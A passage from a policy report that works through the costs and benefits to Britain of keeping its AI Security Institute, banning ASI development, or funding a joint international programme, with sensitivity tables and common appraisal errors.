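Suppose that the British government is choosing between keeping the AI Security Institute, prohibiting ASI development at home, and moving the institute's budget into a joint programme with other countries. The benefit of each to Britain is:

benefit = population × value per life × discount factor × direct cut in risk × (1 + response multiplier)

The Office for National Statistics estimates the British population at about 69 million. The Department for Transport values preventing a death on the roads at roughly £2 million, less than a quarter of the central American figure. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, discounts risks to life at 1.5% a year. If the benefit arrives after ten years, the discount factor is 1 ÷ 1.015¹⁰ = 0.862. Then:

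69 million × £2 million × 0.862 = £119 trillion

Each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk is therefore worth £119 million to Britain, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. The costs below are undiscounted totals for ten years, so every option looks slightly worse than it is. All figures in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations.

**Keeping the institute** would cost £660 million over the decade, at £66 million a year. Other countries already have their own institutes and may not react much to whether Britain keeps one, so a multiplier of zero seems reasonable. To justify its cost, the institute has to cut the risk by 5.6 in a million (660 ÷ 119). That is about three times the earlier estimate, which used a higher value of life and no discounting, but only about 1/1,900 of the decade's AI risk on Ord's figures.

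**Prohibit ASI development.** The main cost is economic. Suppose Google DeepMind and a few other companies move 2,000 researchers abroad, each of whom had added £500,000 a year to British output. Britain would lose £1 billion a year, or £10 billion in total. The true loss could be lower, because some researchers would stay and do other valuable work. British people could also still buy foreign AI, unless the law banned its use as well.

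Most of the dangerous work would continue elsewhere. If 90% of it moves, the multiplier is −0.9, and the ban has to cut risk directly by 840 in a million to be worth its cost. Suppose that Britain hosts 2% of the world's AI risk and that the ban would remove all of it if nobody moved. On Ord's figures, the direct cut is 210 in a million (0.02 × 0.0105). Relocation reduces that cut to 21 in a million, which is worth £2.5 billion, a quarter of the ban's cost.

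The ban does pass if the risk is much higher. At Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk for the decade, the ban directly cuts the risk by 2,000 in a million. Only 200 in a million of that reduction remains, but it is worth £24 billion. This calculation favours the ban, because moving a London team to California might not reduce the risk at all if any leading developer could cause the catastrophe.

**Joining an international programme** would again cost £660 million. If each pound Britain puts in leads other governments to add 50 pence that they wouldn't otherwise have spent, and that money is equally effective, the multiplier is +0.5 and the direct cut in risk has to be only 3.7 in a million.

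The joint programme is better than the institute if a British pound spent there achieves at least two-thirds as much directly as it does at home (1 ÷ 1.5). It may not, because developers gave early access to a particular British team with its own security arrangements, and they may not give it to a committee of ten governments. If the programme failed, Britain would have to rebuild the institute from nothing. Other governments might also cut their own institutes' budgets when they joined, and then the multiplier could be zero or negative.

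### How much the inputs matter

The table shows the direct cut each option needs to break even, in parts per million:

| Change from the main case | Institute | Ban on ASI | Joint programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 840 | 3.7 |
| A life is worth £5.2 million, as on Jones's method | 2.1 | 320 | 1.4 |
| A life is worth £800,000 | 14 | 2,100 | 9.3 |
| Discount rate of 3.5% | 6.7 | 1,020 | 4.5 |
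| The catastrophe kills 5/9 of people | 10 | 1,510 | 6.7 |
| Worse reactions: multipliers of −0.3, −0.99 and 0 | 7.9 | 8,400 | 5.6 |
| Better reactions: multipliers of +0.3, 0 and +1 | 4.3 | 84 | 2.8 |

The £800,000 is 40 remaining years of life multiplied by £20,000 a year. That is the lower end of the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE, Britain's medicines adviser, long recommended for each year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley think this range has no better justification than the American $50,000. They note that the Treasury has recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidents, because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. The same reasoning might apply to a catastrophe.

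To pass, the institute never has to cut the risk by more than 14 in a million, about 1/750 of the decade's risk on Ord's figures. The choice of discount rate hardly matters. Whether the ban passes depends almost entirely on how other countries react. With a direct cut of 210 in a million, it passes only in the last row, where those reactions cancel out.

Browne's proposal has a second step, though, and the main case leaves it out. If a British ban made a global ban more likely, that could easily be worth more than anything it achieved in Britain. Suppose that a global treaty would halve the decade's risk, a cut of 5,250 in a million. The table shows how much a British ban would have to raise the chance of such a treaty to justify its cost, if it had no other effect:

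| Kind of ban | Cost over ten years | Required rise in the chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow law that doesn't affect current work, with inspectors costing £10 million a year | £100m | 0.016 percentage points |
| A law that drives frontier research abroad | £10bn | 1.6 points |
| A vague law that also deters ordinary AI businesses and costs 0.1% of GDP | £30bn | 4.8 points |

A rise of 1.6 points is a lot to expect from a country that can't make either leader sign. The narrow law needs only about 1 chance in 6,000, but the features that make it cheap also make it a poor signal. The government would have to judge whether such a gesture helps at all or, as Leicht argues, makes a treaty less likely.

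Britain could also keep the institute and offer a joint programme another £20 million a year, on the condition that other governments contribute £80 million a year. It would pay only if they accepted, and its £200 million over the decade would then help fund £1 billion of work. To justify Britain's spending, that work would have to cut the risk by 1.7 in a million, compared with 8.4 in a million if Britain paid for the whole programme itself. But if the other governments would have spent £40 million a year anyway, Britain should count only the benefits of the remaining £60 million a year.

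### Errors that spoil the calculation

The United Kingdom scored 74.6 out of 100 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, but this score can't be used as the probability that Britain could bring about the treaty, because a country could raise its score by publishing more papers without becoming any better at persuading China. A supporter of the ban who misused the score in this way would value the ban at £466 billion (0.746 × 0.00525 × £119 trillion).

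A calculation meant to cover only British citizens can also easily include foreigners by mistake. The world has about 119 times as many people as Britain. If the government valued everyone's life equally, the £10 billion ban would need a net risk reduction of only 0.7 in a million instead of 84. A minister who uses the worldwide benefit shouldn't then compare the result with a hospital programme assessed only on its benefits to British patients.

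Institutes tend to claim credit for everything they find, including flaws that others would have found anyway. Suppose British testers discover flaws in a model, and fixing them cuts the risk by 10 in a million, so the institute seems to pass comfortably. If the developer or American testers would have found 70% of those flaws before anybody exploited them, the British contribution is only 3 in a million, and the institute fails. To estimate that share, the government could ask developers which flaws were new to them, or have two institutes test the same model separately and compare their lists.

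Finally, an appraisal overstates a policy's value if it ignores the chance that the policy increases the risk. British testers might miss an important problem with a model, and its developer might release it sooner because they had found nothing wrong. Suppose that the institute has an 80% chance of cutting the risk by 10 in a million and a 20% chance of raising it by 30 in a million. The average effect is a cut of 2 in a million, worth £238 million, which is much less than the institute costs.

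The narrow ban can fail in the same way, however cheap it is. Suppose it has a 60% chance of making a treaty 0.1 percentage points more likely, and a 40% chance of making one 0.2 points less likely because Americans see it as foreign interference. On average, the ban would make a treaty 0.02 points less likely, and Britain would pay £100 million for a policy that does its citizens £125 million of expected harm.
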